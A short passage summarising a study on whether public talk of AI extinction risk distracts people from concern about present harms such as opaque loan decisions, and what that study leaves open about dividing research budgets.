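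Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present problems, and found that it didn't. Participants were already more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about the immediate ones. Kleinberg and Mullainathan had wanted people to worry about opaque loan decisions before worrying about all-powerful machines. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that the public can worry about both, but they don't show how a government or a university should divide a fixed research budget between them.
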